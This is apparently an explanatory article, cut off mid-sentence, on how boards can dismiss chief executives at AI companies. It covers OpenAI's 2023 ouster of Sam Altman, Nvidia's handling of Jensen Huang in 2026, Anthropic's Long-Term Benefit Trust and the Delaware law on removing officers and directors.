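# How boards dismiss chief executives at AI companies, and how those decisions are recorded, investigated and reviewed

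## What a board does, and what happened at OpenAI and Nvidia

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive, who runs the company, and can usually dismiss them. Boards rarely dismiss a founder whose business is growing. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive and one of its founders, and agreed within days to take him back. Three years later Jensen Huang, who had led the chipmaker Nvidia since co-founding it in 1993, resigned shortly after his board announced an investigation that concerned him. The board reinstated him 11 days later.

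OpenAI develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI and many of its competitors use to train and run these models. The two companies also have different legal forms, which affected what their directors could do and whom they had to answer to.

### Directors, officers and shareholders

The law treats a corporation as a person separate from its owners and staff, so someone has to make decisions for it. This is the job of the board, a group of perhaps five to fifteen directors who oversee the business, approve its largest decisions and appoint its officers. Officers are the senior executives with authority to act in the company's name, such as the president or the chief financial officer. The chief executive is the most senior officer and runs the company from day to day. Most directors have other careers and no role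 in daily management. They meet several times a year and depend on the officers for much of what they know about the company.

A chair leads the board. Nvidia had no chair until the day Huang resigned, when the directors appointed Harvey Jones, whom the company called its "first-ever" chair. According to The Straits Times' *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test* (2026), only one other company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lacked a full-time chair.

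Shareholders own the company and elect its directors, normally once a year, but the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders who dislike the board's choice can vote against the directors who made it, sell their shares, or in some circumstances sue. Nvidia's shareholders vote in June. Erick Russell, the Connecticut treasurer, who helps decide how his state's retirement funds vote, has said the directors must first show him that they exercise independent judgment. Politicians have no vote, though they may have influence. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said of Huang's position that "the buck stops with the board", although The Straits Times also reported that President Donald Trump had pressured the directors to bring Huang back.

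In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's for-profit company, in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and Microsoft's investment gave it no vote on whether Altman stayed.

### Losing the job and losing the seat

Many chief executives are also directors, with a seat and a vote on the board. Dismissing someone as chief executive and removing them from the board are separate acts, often with different rules, and neither causes the other.

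The OpenAI case shows that a board seat and an executive job are separate positions. OpenAI's account of the events lists Altman's termination as chief executive separately from his and Greg Brockman's removal from the board. Brockman was both chair of the board and OpenAI's president. The directors removed him from the board but kept him as president, and he resigned within hours. Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023 but did not rejoin the board until March 2024, after a law firm had finished reviewing his dismissal. Huang, by contrast, resigned as Nvidia's president, chief executive and director at the same time, and Nvidia restored him to all three positions together while its own investigation was still running.

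At most companies with shareholders, the board can dismiss a chief executive, but only the shareholders can remove him as a director. A dismissed chief executive may therefore stay on the board, with a vote and a right to see board papers, unless he resigns or the shareholders remove him. OpenAI's directors did not face that difficulty, because the nonprofit's bylaws (its internal rules) let a majority of directors remove a fellow director.

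### Independence and duty

A non-employee director is a board member who does not work for the company. OpenAI had three in November 2023: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University policy centre. The other three directors worked for OpenAI: Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

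An independent director has no tie to the company or its chief executive that could sway the decision at hand. A non-employee director, who sits on the board but has no job at the company, may still have such a tie. Kimbal Musk, for example, served for years as a non-employee director of the carmaker Tesla, but he is the brother of its chief executive, Elon Musk, and would not be considered independent in deciding whether Elon Musk should keep his post.

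Tests of a director's independence vary with their purpose. Nasdaq, where Nvidia's shares trade, requires most of a listed company's directors to be independent, and excludes, among others, anyone who has worked for the company in the past three years. A court reviewing a particular decision can look more closely at friendships, business dealings and old loyalties, so a director who meets Nasdaq's requirements may still not be independent in the court's view. Long service is hard to assess because it can give a director the knowledge to challenge a chief executive or a reason not to. Jones has served alongside Huang since joining Nvidia's board in 1993, the year the company was founded, and Nasdaq sets no limit on tenure. Nvidia has said that only independent directors sit on the committee investigating the events around Huang, but its announcements of the investigation do not name them,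 so outsiders cannot easily check this.

All directors, including independent ones, and all officers owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the organisation and, in a charity, for its purpose. Care means roughly that directors inform themselves before they decide, by reading the papers, asking questions and getting advice on what they do not understand. A director who votes to dismiss a chief executive without asking what happened may be failing in that duty. Loyalty means that directors put the organisation's interests ahead of their own, which a director may not be doing if he or she votes to keep a chief executive because the two have invested together.

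An organisation's purpose affects what counts as a good reason to dismiss its leader. When Nvidia reinstated Huang, Jones called the decision "in the best interests of our stockholders, employees, partners and customers". OpenAI's directors in 2023 served a nonprofit whose stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do) benefits all of humanity. In principle, they could dismiss a chief executive who endangered that mission even if investors in the for-profit company lost money as a result. Nvidia's directors could also accept a loss, but they would have to connect it to the long-term good of the company and its stockholders.

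### Why Delaware law keeps coming up

An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever its offices are. Courts apply that state's law to the company's internal affairs, including what directors owe the company and who can dismiss whom. Nvidia has its headquarters in Santa Clara, California, but is incorporated in Delaware, according to the *Form 8-K* (2026) it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to report Huang's resignation. OpenAI's nonprofit is also a Delaware corporation with its offices in California.

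Companies choose Delaware largely for its courts. Its Court of Chancery handles corporate disputes constantly and decides them without a jury, and generations of rulings let lawyers predict fairly well how a judge will see a boardroom decision. Some companies leave, as Tesla did when it moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. Delaware companies are also subject to other laws. State attorneys general supervise charities such as OpenAI's nonprofit, and federal securities law determines much of what Nvidia must disclose and when, because the public can buy its shares. Nvidia therefore had to report Huang's departure in a public filing within days, while OpenAI, which had no publicly traded shares in 2023, did not have to file such a report about Altman's.

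### Why the power matters at an AI company

Directors of an ordinary company can judge its chief executive partly by sales, the share price and complaints from large investors. Directors of a company building frontier AI also have to judge whether the chief executive has systems tested properly before release, tells the board the truth and keeps the company to the purpose for which it was founded. The usual signals may look excellent even when the chief executive is failing at these things, and skipping a safety test may even increase revenue by letting the company sell its product sooner. Employees and investors who own a share of the company also gain from its growth, so they have less reason than usual to raise the alarm.

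Candour is especially important here because part-time directors see mostly what the chief executive shows them. If a board stops believing him, it can no longer rely on what he reports about safety or anything else. OpenAI's board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OpenAI's summary, the review also found that the board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. On those findings, the case is better evidence of what happens when directors and a chief executive no longer trust each other than of a board stopping a company on safety grounds, which is how people often cite it. At an AI developer, though, questions of trust and safety are hard to separate fully.

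Nvidia's directors faced more obvious pressure from good results. Barrett (2026) reported in *Nvidia's board rules out Huang's return, as chipmaker posts blowout quarter* that the board declined to take Huang back on the day the company announced record quarterly results. The board changed its mind within a week. It had to consider foreign intelligence and export controls, the American rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but not whether an AI model was safe to release. The directors' experience is therefore more useful for understanding the pressures around a successful leader than for understanding how a board should weigh technical risk.

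Boards also have reasons for restraint. Directors can misjudge a leader, and removing a capable one may harm the mission they want to protect. WilmerHale found that OpenAI's board had not expected its decision to destabilise the company. The more a company depends on one person, the more harm the board may do by using its legal power to dismiss them. Senators who questioned Huang in December 2026 spoke of "significant key man risk" at Nvidia, and he told them that the company had no system for designating an heir.

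### OpenAI: a timeline

- 17 November 2023: The board dismisses Altman as chief executive and removes him and Brockman as directors. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive.
- 19 November: The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch.
- 20 November: More than 700 of about 770 employees threaten to leave unless the board resigns.
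- 21 November: Altman and OpenAI agree on his return, under a largely new board that includes neither him nor Brockman.
- 8 December: A committee of the new board hires WilmerHale to review the dismissal.
- 8 March 2024: OpenAI announces that the review is complete. Altman rejoins the board.
- 2025 and 2026: People who took part in the events testify about them under oath.

### Nvidia: a timeline

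- 8 November 2026: Nvidia announces an investigation under a committee of independent directors, citing reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. The board expresses confidence in him.
- 10 November: Nvidia's independent directors announce that they have hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm, Wachtell Lipton.
- 12 November: Nvidia announces Huang's resignation. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, becomes interim chief executive.
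- 17 November: The board rules out Huang's return.
- 23 November: Nvidia announces that the board has voted unanimously to reinstate him.
- 3 December: Huang testifies before a Senate committee.
- 4 December: Nvidia notifies the SEC that its quarterly report will be late. The investigation remains open.

### A resignation, and how far it compares

Some accounts of the Nvidia case give dates a day earlier. The board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November and announced it the next morning. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO 11 Days After Resignation* (2026) dates the formal decision to reinstate him to 22 November, a day before the announcement. The resignation and reinstatement are 11 days apart with either set of dates.

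The investigation has grown. At first, the board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets, and that Huang supported the review and would cooperate. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reported that by early December the investigators were examining whether Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, had broken American law or company policy, and were also checking for breaches of export-control rules.

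Nvidia announced Huang's departure as a resignation, which limits its comparison with Altman's. A board that dismisses a chief executive needs a reason it can defend, a valid vote and a record of both, whereas a board only has to accept a resignation. Chief executives sometimes resign because directors have made clear that they will otherwise be dismissed, but neither Nvidia's filing nor its press release gives a reason for Huang's departure or indicates that anyone asked him to go. In the press release, Nvidia thanks him for his "immeasurable contributions". The case therefore shows little about how a board proves its grounds or votes a leader out, but a great deal about the steps that follow a departure, from appointing an interim chief executive to deciding on a return before an investigation has ended.

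The board could still dismiss Huang. John Busenbark, a business professor at Notre Dame, told Reuters after the Senate hearing that it would most likely do so, even though that would go against a decision it had made only days before. Bill Birmingham, head of research at the investment firm Rex Financial, thought a dismissal was very unlikely before the directors had their own investigators' findings.

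## Establishing who can remove the chief executive

Nvidia's directors can dismiss its chief executive, Jensen Huang, because Delaware law gives a board that power unless the company's own documents give it to someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic have more complicated documents. At each company, a body outside the business chooses most or all of the directors, who decide whether the chief executive stays. To find out who can remove the chief executive there, a director or an outsider has to read several documents and know which one prevails if they conflict.

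### The documents and their rank

State law ranks highest among the rules that determine who can remove a chief executive. Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts a company's business under the management or direction of its board, "except as may be otherwise provided" in that law or in the company's certificate of incorporation. Lawyers use that exception to set up unusual governance structures.

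The certificate of incorporation creates the company. Founders file it with the state, so anyone can order a copy, even when the company is private. It sets out the classes of shares and which class elects which directors. It may also contain a clause that gives someone other than the board a say over the chief executive.

Bylaws rank below the certificate of incorporation and cover meetings, votes and officers. Listed companies publish theirs through the SEC, while private companies can usually keep them confidential. The bylaws OpenAI adopted in January 2016 are public because it had to attach them to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) when it registered as a charity in California.

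Investors often also sign a shareholder agreement, which is usually confidential. In it they may promise to vote for one another's nominees, or the company may promise not to take certain steps without an investor's consent. Delaware's statute has expressly allowed companies to make such promises since 2024, so a large investor could in principle hold a veto over the chief executive's dismissal that appears in neither the certificate nor the bylaws.

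The employment contract comes last, since it rarely stops a board from dismissing anyone, though it can make the dismissal expensive. Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, the board could remove any officer with or without cause, subject to any contractual rights the officer had. An officer with such rights could claim money afterwards but could not insist on keeping the job.

Companies amend all of these documents, often just before they raise money or go public, so the date on a copy matters as much as its wording.

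### Removing an officer and removing a director

Under Section 142(b) of Delaware's corporation law, the bylaws or the board determine how a company chooses its officers and how long they serve. An officer stays until a successor takes over or until the officer's "earlier resignation or removal". The subsection does not specify who may remove an officer, and some shareholders have tried to claim that power for themselves.

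John Gorman, a majority shareholder, relied on a bylaw that let shareholders remove officers. According to *Does The Power To Choose Not Include The Power To Remove?*, a note by the law firm Allen Matkins, he argued that section 142(b) allowed this because it leaves officers' terms to the bylaws. The Court of Chancery disagreed and struck the bylaw down in July 2015. Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone* reports the judge's reasoning that the bylaw "would unduly interfere with directors' management prerogatives". The same note explains that a certificate, unlike a bylaw, can reserve the power for shareholders if it does so expressly.

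In a later case, a shareholder tried to remove a chief executive named Schroeder without relying on a bylaw, by signing a written consent, which can take the place of a vote at a meeting. The court examined the company's certificate, bylaws and stockholders' agreement and found the consent ineffective without holding a trial. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (2018) reports that the court ruled this way because only the board can hire and fire officers. A majority shareholder who wants to remove a chief executive therefore has to replace the directors first and rely on the new board to vote for the dismissal.

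Under section 141(k), shareholders can vote to remove a director with or without cause. The law firm Morris James (2016) describes two exceptions, in which a company may require cause. One is for a classified board, whose directors serve staggered terms so that only some of them face election each year. The other is for cumulative voting, which lets shareholders give all their votes to one candidate. Directors cannot remove a fellow director. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the Court of Chancery repeated that rule in *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), when it rejected a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk the board.

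Companies have also tried to make directors harder to remove. In *Frechter v. Zier* (2017), the court struck down a bylaw that required two-thirds of shareholder votes to remove a director, because section 141(k) requires only a majority. Mondaq also has an account of this ruling. A requirement for more than a majority has to be in the certificate rather than the bylaws, which is one reason to read the certificate first.

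Section 141(k) also provides that if the certificate gives one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, by default only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. This matters at AI companies because a company can create a class with a single share, give that share the right to elect a majority of the board, and issue it to a trusted body. Ordinary investors then cannot elect those directors or remove them without cause.

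Delaware lets a nonprofit corporation without shareholders have voting members instead. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, from December 2015, provided for no stock and no members. Its bylaws, adopted a month later, made the directors the only members and gave them the exclusive right to elect and remove directors. The two documents are inconsistent, but neither gave anyone outside the board a vote. A company's directors cannot remove a fellow director, but OpenAI's directors could because they were also its members.

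### OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI's 2016 bylaws made its president the chief executive and said that officers served "at the pleasure of the Board". The directors decided by majority, elected one another every year, and were the only people who could amend the bylaws. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* relied on the same 2016 text to explain the events of November 2023. The board could have amended the bylaws before it dismissed Altman, so the 2016 text is good but not conclusive evidence of the rules then in force.

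The nonprofit controlled the business through a chain of companies. According to a structure chart from late 2022 that Fortune (2023) reviewed, the nonprofit had full governance rights over a holding company owned by employees and minority investors, including Microsoft. The investors had a right to a share of any profits but no right to influence decisions. The dismissal surprised them, and one told Fortune that nobody had informed the investors beforehand.

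OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) is the contract investors accepted for one of the investment companies in OpenAI's structure. It opens with a warning that the duty to OpenAI's mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that the company may never make one.

In 2023, a single board could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, and only its directors could replace directors.

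### OpenAI since October 2025

When OpenAI restructured on 28 October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The Group now has conventional shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group at the time of the change, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

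The Foundation's power over the board comes from its Class N shares, not its 26% equity stake. These shares carry the sole right to appoint the Group's directors and a right to remove them. Bracy (2026) points out in the opinion piece *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole equity stake and still choose the board.

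OpenAI writes that the Foundation "can replace directors at any time", but shareholders can also remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that campaigned against the change, cites a clause in the Group's certificate that lets shareholders do this by a two-thirds vote, although those other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The coalition thinks this weakens the Foundation because investors could remove directors who care too much about the mission.

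If the vote counts all shares as they stood in October 2025, investors could remove directors without the Foundation only if holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares agreed, including Microsoft. They also could not choose the replacements, because only the Foundation appoints directors. New share issues can reduce the Foundation's percentage and make removal easier.

The Group's board can dismiss the chief executive, but this seems to require more than a simple majority. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), an item in an e-commerce newsletter, summarises an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to that summary, bylaws of October 2025 require two-thirds of the Group's non-employee directors to agree to the dismissal, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board had been enough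 before.

That is a second-hand account of one side's witness, and part of its arithmetic does not fit the rule it describes. According to the newsletter, Altman needed the support of only two other directors to keep his job. That would be correct if all seven voting directors at the time took part, because dismissing him would take five votes. If only the six non-employee directors vote, four votes are enough to dismiss him, so three directors must refuse for him to stay.

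Two more directors joined both boards in July 2026, bringing the Foundation's board to ten and the Group's to nine. Eight of the Group's nine directors are non-employees, so a two-thirds rule would now require six of their votes, one more than a simple majority. The Foundation could resolve a deadlock by replacing the Group directors who blocked the dismissal, which would take six of ten votes if its board still decides by simple majority.

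The Foundation and the Group have nearly the same directors. Every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs its safety committee, sat on the Group's board in the summer of 2026. Altman sits on both. Kolter attends the Group's meetings without a vote but has one at the Foundation, so he could be the sixth vote to replace the Group's directors even though he could not vote to dismiss Altman directly. Otherwise, a director who would not dismiss Altman as a member of one board is unlikely to do so as a member of the other. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged that a repeat of November 2023 was possible in theory but extremely unlikely in practice, because Altman by then had much more control over the nonprofit's board. The article appeared after OpenAI announced its plan to keep the nonprofit in charge but before it carried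 out the plan.

### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its recapitalization. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in his state. OpenAI had first planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits pressure from both offices for the change of plan.

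Both made the Foundation's power over the Group's board a condition. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), that power lasts as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and the Foundation's board decides whether to give them up. The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets, issue more Class N shares or, with narrow exceptions, create any other share that votes on directors. Requiring approval for new shares stops the Group's managers from diluting the Foundation's control on their own.

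California required that most of the Group's directors be independent, and let the Group's board decide whether a director's outside ties could compromise their judgment. Only independent directors may sit on the committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on the different duties they owe each.

By late October 2026, at least one Foundation director besides Kolter had to be off the Group's board, which would slightly reduce the overlap between the two boards. The Californian text specifies a "current" director, which suggests someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026) found in September that OpenAI had not yet named anyone. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, serve on both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Altman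 is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board is mostly independent on a narrow definition, but Not For Private Gain argues that a majority of the directors have business ties that could affect their judgment.

The attorneys general set stricter terms on safety than company law normally does. A public benefit corporation's directors usually balance the public purpose against shareholders' interests, but on safety and security issues the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the Group to reduce a risk or halt a release, even when the model has satisfied the company's own risk thresholds. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other releases.

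The committee can stop a model but cannot dismiss anyone. If the chief executive keeps bringing it unsafe models, only the Group's board can replace him. Whether the mission-only rule would govern that decision depends on what "safety and security issues" covers. The rule would probably apply to a dismissal for overriding the committee, but probably not to one for misleading the board about something else, such as a financial interest. In that case, the directors could weigh the cost to shareholders. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. Directors who expect to rely on the rule would do well to get a legal opinion in advance.

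The states do not have to approve a dismissal either. California gets at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state, but this requirement does not cover a change of chief executive.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was a public benefit corporation from the start. Its certificate of incorporation commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains how the company added a trust to this structure. The trustees hold a special class of share, Class T, that lets them elect directors, and the number they could elect grew over time.

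Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and says its arrangements are meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, much as the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit did. The Trust can remove the Anthropic directors it elects.

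In early October 2026, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) went through the company's certificate in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The board had seven seats. Holders of common shares elected two directors, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are Anthropic's chief executive and president. Investors with preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi. The Trust elected the other four, and three of those seats were filled, by Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis.

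Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic describes the Trust's role as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders, and under Delaware's default rule only the board can remove an officer. The trustees would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him and then leave the decision to them. Those directors would owe their duties to the company and its purpose, so the trustees could not simply tell them how to vote.

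With one seat vacant, the board had six directors, and the Trust's three could not outvote the other three. The certificate gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie, which, read literally, would have let Amodei settle a deadlock over his own dismissal. A court would scrutinize such a vote because he would have an obvious personal interest in it. The Trust could avoid the problem by filling the seat, which would give its directors four of the seven votes.

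The rules for changing the Trust's powers are harder to trace. Loops found nothing in the certificate that lets other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one requires the Trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, which is a separate contract. But when it announced the Trust in 2023, it disclosed that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' agreement. It did not give the percentages, so outsiders cannot tell how secure the trustees are.

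Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Under the terms in its prospectus, the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the Trust keeps the authority to appoint a majority of the directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The founders therefore cannot choose most of the board. But if their votes count in the same way toward the supermajority needed to change the Trust, outside investors could not change it without their support.

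OpenAI has not yet gone through the same change. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain cited reports that OpenAI planned to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and asked it to confirm that the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract would survive. Loops expected Anthropic to amend its certificate again just before its offering, as companies commonly do. Anyone checking OpenAI's structure should expect the same.

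### Companies that a founder controls

In a controlled company, one person or group holds enough votes to choose the board. Founders usually get this control through two classes of shares, one with extra votes. The directors still have the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but whoever controls the votes can replace those directors. Delaware law lets shareholders act by written consent unless the company's certificate of incorporation forbids it, so they need not wait for an annual meeting to do this.

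Meta, which develops Llama and other AI models, is the simplest example of this arrangement. Mark Zuckerberg is its chief executive and chair, and holds most of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. In 2025 he had about 61% of the votes although he owned well under a fifth of the shares. His votes are enough to elect the directors, so he could replace them if they dismissed him.

A founder's voting majority protects a chief executive only when the founder holds the job or supports the person who does. At Alphabet, the parent of Google, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes, mainly through shares with ten votes each. They sit on the board, but the chief executive is Sundar Pichai, who has no comparable block of votes. The founders' control makes Pichai easier to dismiss if they agree that he should go, and very hard to dismiss if they do not.

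SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Who could dismiss Elon Musk from SpaceX therefore depends first on Texas law and the company's certificate, and the Delaware cases on officers do not settle it.

Nvidia has no controlling shareholder. Huang owns less than 4% of the company, and each share carries one vote. Other shareholders elect the directors he depends on, so his strong position in November 2026 came from his importance to the business, not his votes.

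### Stronger directors, or directors without allies

Supporters of structures like the Foundation and the Trust argue that they let directors make a decision that costs investors money without being voted out. An ordinary board that dismissed a successful chief executive on safety grounds might face opposition from angry funds at the next election of directors. OpenAI Group's investors cannot elect any directors, and Anthropic's can elect only a minority. The mission also lets directors accept a financial loss, and OpenAI Group's certificate forbids its directors to consider such losses when deciding safety questions.

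The structures also keep out buyers who might want a different board. *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reported that in February 2025, after an unsolicited offer from Musk, the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence. The same rights can protect whoever already runs the company. Not For Private Gain argued that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to the Group and its chief executive, their power to appoint directors mainly strengthens them against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

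Critics have a more practical worry, which is that a board that doesn't answer to shareholders can't turn to them for support. Directors at a listed company who face a revolt can explain themselves to large investors, ask for their votes, and point to the result. OpenAI's directors could not do this in 2023 because they had told the investors nothing, the investors had no vote, and the nonprofit's public beneficiaries could not organise on its behalf. The board had full power to dismiss Altman, but it agreed to take him back within five days.

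Staffing adds to the isolation. In the 80,000 Hours interview *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote Not For Private Gain's two assessments, doubted that the safety committee's four part-time directors would have the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions of dollars. He wanted them to hire their own staff. Not For Private Gain found no public sign by September 2026 that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the Group. Kolter did testify that the committee met no pushback when it used its authority to delay models. But delaying a model is a much smaller confrontation than dismissing the chief executive.

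Anthropic's arrangement has not faced a comparable public test. If the Trust's directors dismissed Amodei, they would keep their seats, but the founders, if they stayed together, might oppose them with 50.1% of the votes. The founders could then block a merger or any other step that needs general shareholder approval. OpenAI's experience suggests that trustees and directors should know which investors, executives and employees would support them before they act, because their governing documents guarantee only the votes to dismiss a chief executive.

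The table shows who has the formal power to remove the chief executive. "Majority" means more than half of the directors voting at a valid meeting, which is the usual rule unless a company's documents require more.

| Company | Body that can dismiss the chief executive | Votes needed | Who can replace that body |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | The nonprofit's board | Majority, under the 2016 bylaws | The directors themselves |
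| OpenAI Group, since October 2025 | The Group's board | Two-thirds of non-employee directors, according to Schizer's analysis | The Foundation's board. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, within limits, but cannot appoint new ones |
| Anthropic, since November 2026 | The board | Majority. In October 2026 the chief executive broke ties | The Trust, for a majority of seats |
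| Nvidia | The board | Majority | Shareholders, none of whom has control |
| Meta | The board | Majority | Zuckerberg, through his majority of the votes |
| Alphabet | The board | Majority | Page and Brin, if they vote together |

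## Gathering and testing the evidence

A board with enough votes to dismiss its chief executive still has to find out what he has done, largely from people who work for him. His staff write the papers that directors read before meetings, and other executives usually speak to the board at his invitation. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, but a director with good reason to think a report is false cannot rely on it in good faith. Directors may also inspect the company's books and records for a purpose related to their job, though this helps only if they have some idea of what to look for.

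OpenAI's former directors have testified about this difficulty. Elon Musk, who co-founded and funded OpenAI, sued the company and Sam Altman for abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk's lawyers used the 2023 dismissal to attack Altman's honesty, while OpenAI's lawyers asked how well his accusers had checked their facts. Tasha McCauley, one of the three non-employee directors in 2023, told the court that the board's job was to oversee the business beneath it. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said "our primary way to do that was being called into question" because the directors did not trust the information they received.

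### What the directors said Altman had not told them

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, another non-employee director, testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom. Shivon Zilis, also a director in 2022, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of notice. Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but her account matches Toner's.

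Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board as part of the deal for Altman's return, answered Toner in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. This may explain why nobody thought the board needed to know in advance, but it does not contradict Toner's claim that nobody told her.

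The second complaint was about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, although he presented himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman testified that he never received any money from it. Lopatto (2026) reported that he had been its general partner, a role with legal control, only temporarily and because he was the one member of the executive team without OpenAI equity. His testimony addresses whether he profited but not whether he told the directors, which board minutes or a conflict-of-interest form might settle.

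Toner also said in the interview that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes several times. At the trial, Altman denied misleading anyone in the company, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Toner's own seat was also in dispute. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. She said Altman then started "lying to other board members" to push her out (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. McCauley testified that Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

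Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, said in evidence that he considered it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper. He also said that he had discussed with Altman whether to ask Toner to leave the board, and had at one point supported the idea. Altman therefore had a genuine issue to raise about Toner, even if he misrepresented McCauley's opinion to colleagues.

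Failing to mention a product release may be carelessness or a poor habit of reporting, but inventing a colleague's opinion would be much harder to excuse. The directors could test that allegation themselves by asking McCauley what she had said and the other director what he had heard.

### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever assembled much of the written case against Altman. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, he testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had thought it impossible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The balance changed when several directors left in quick succession. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her about his concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Sutskever recalled that after he talked to the three non-employee directors,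 one of them, most likely Adam D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. When a lawyer later asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever said "Termination". Only D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, whom he called the independent directors, were discussing the matter, so he sent the memo only to them. He thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". Because he feared a leak, he used a form of email that deletes itself. He also sent the board a similar memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

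Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She also told him much of what he wrote around them, and he checked little of it:

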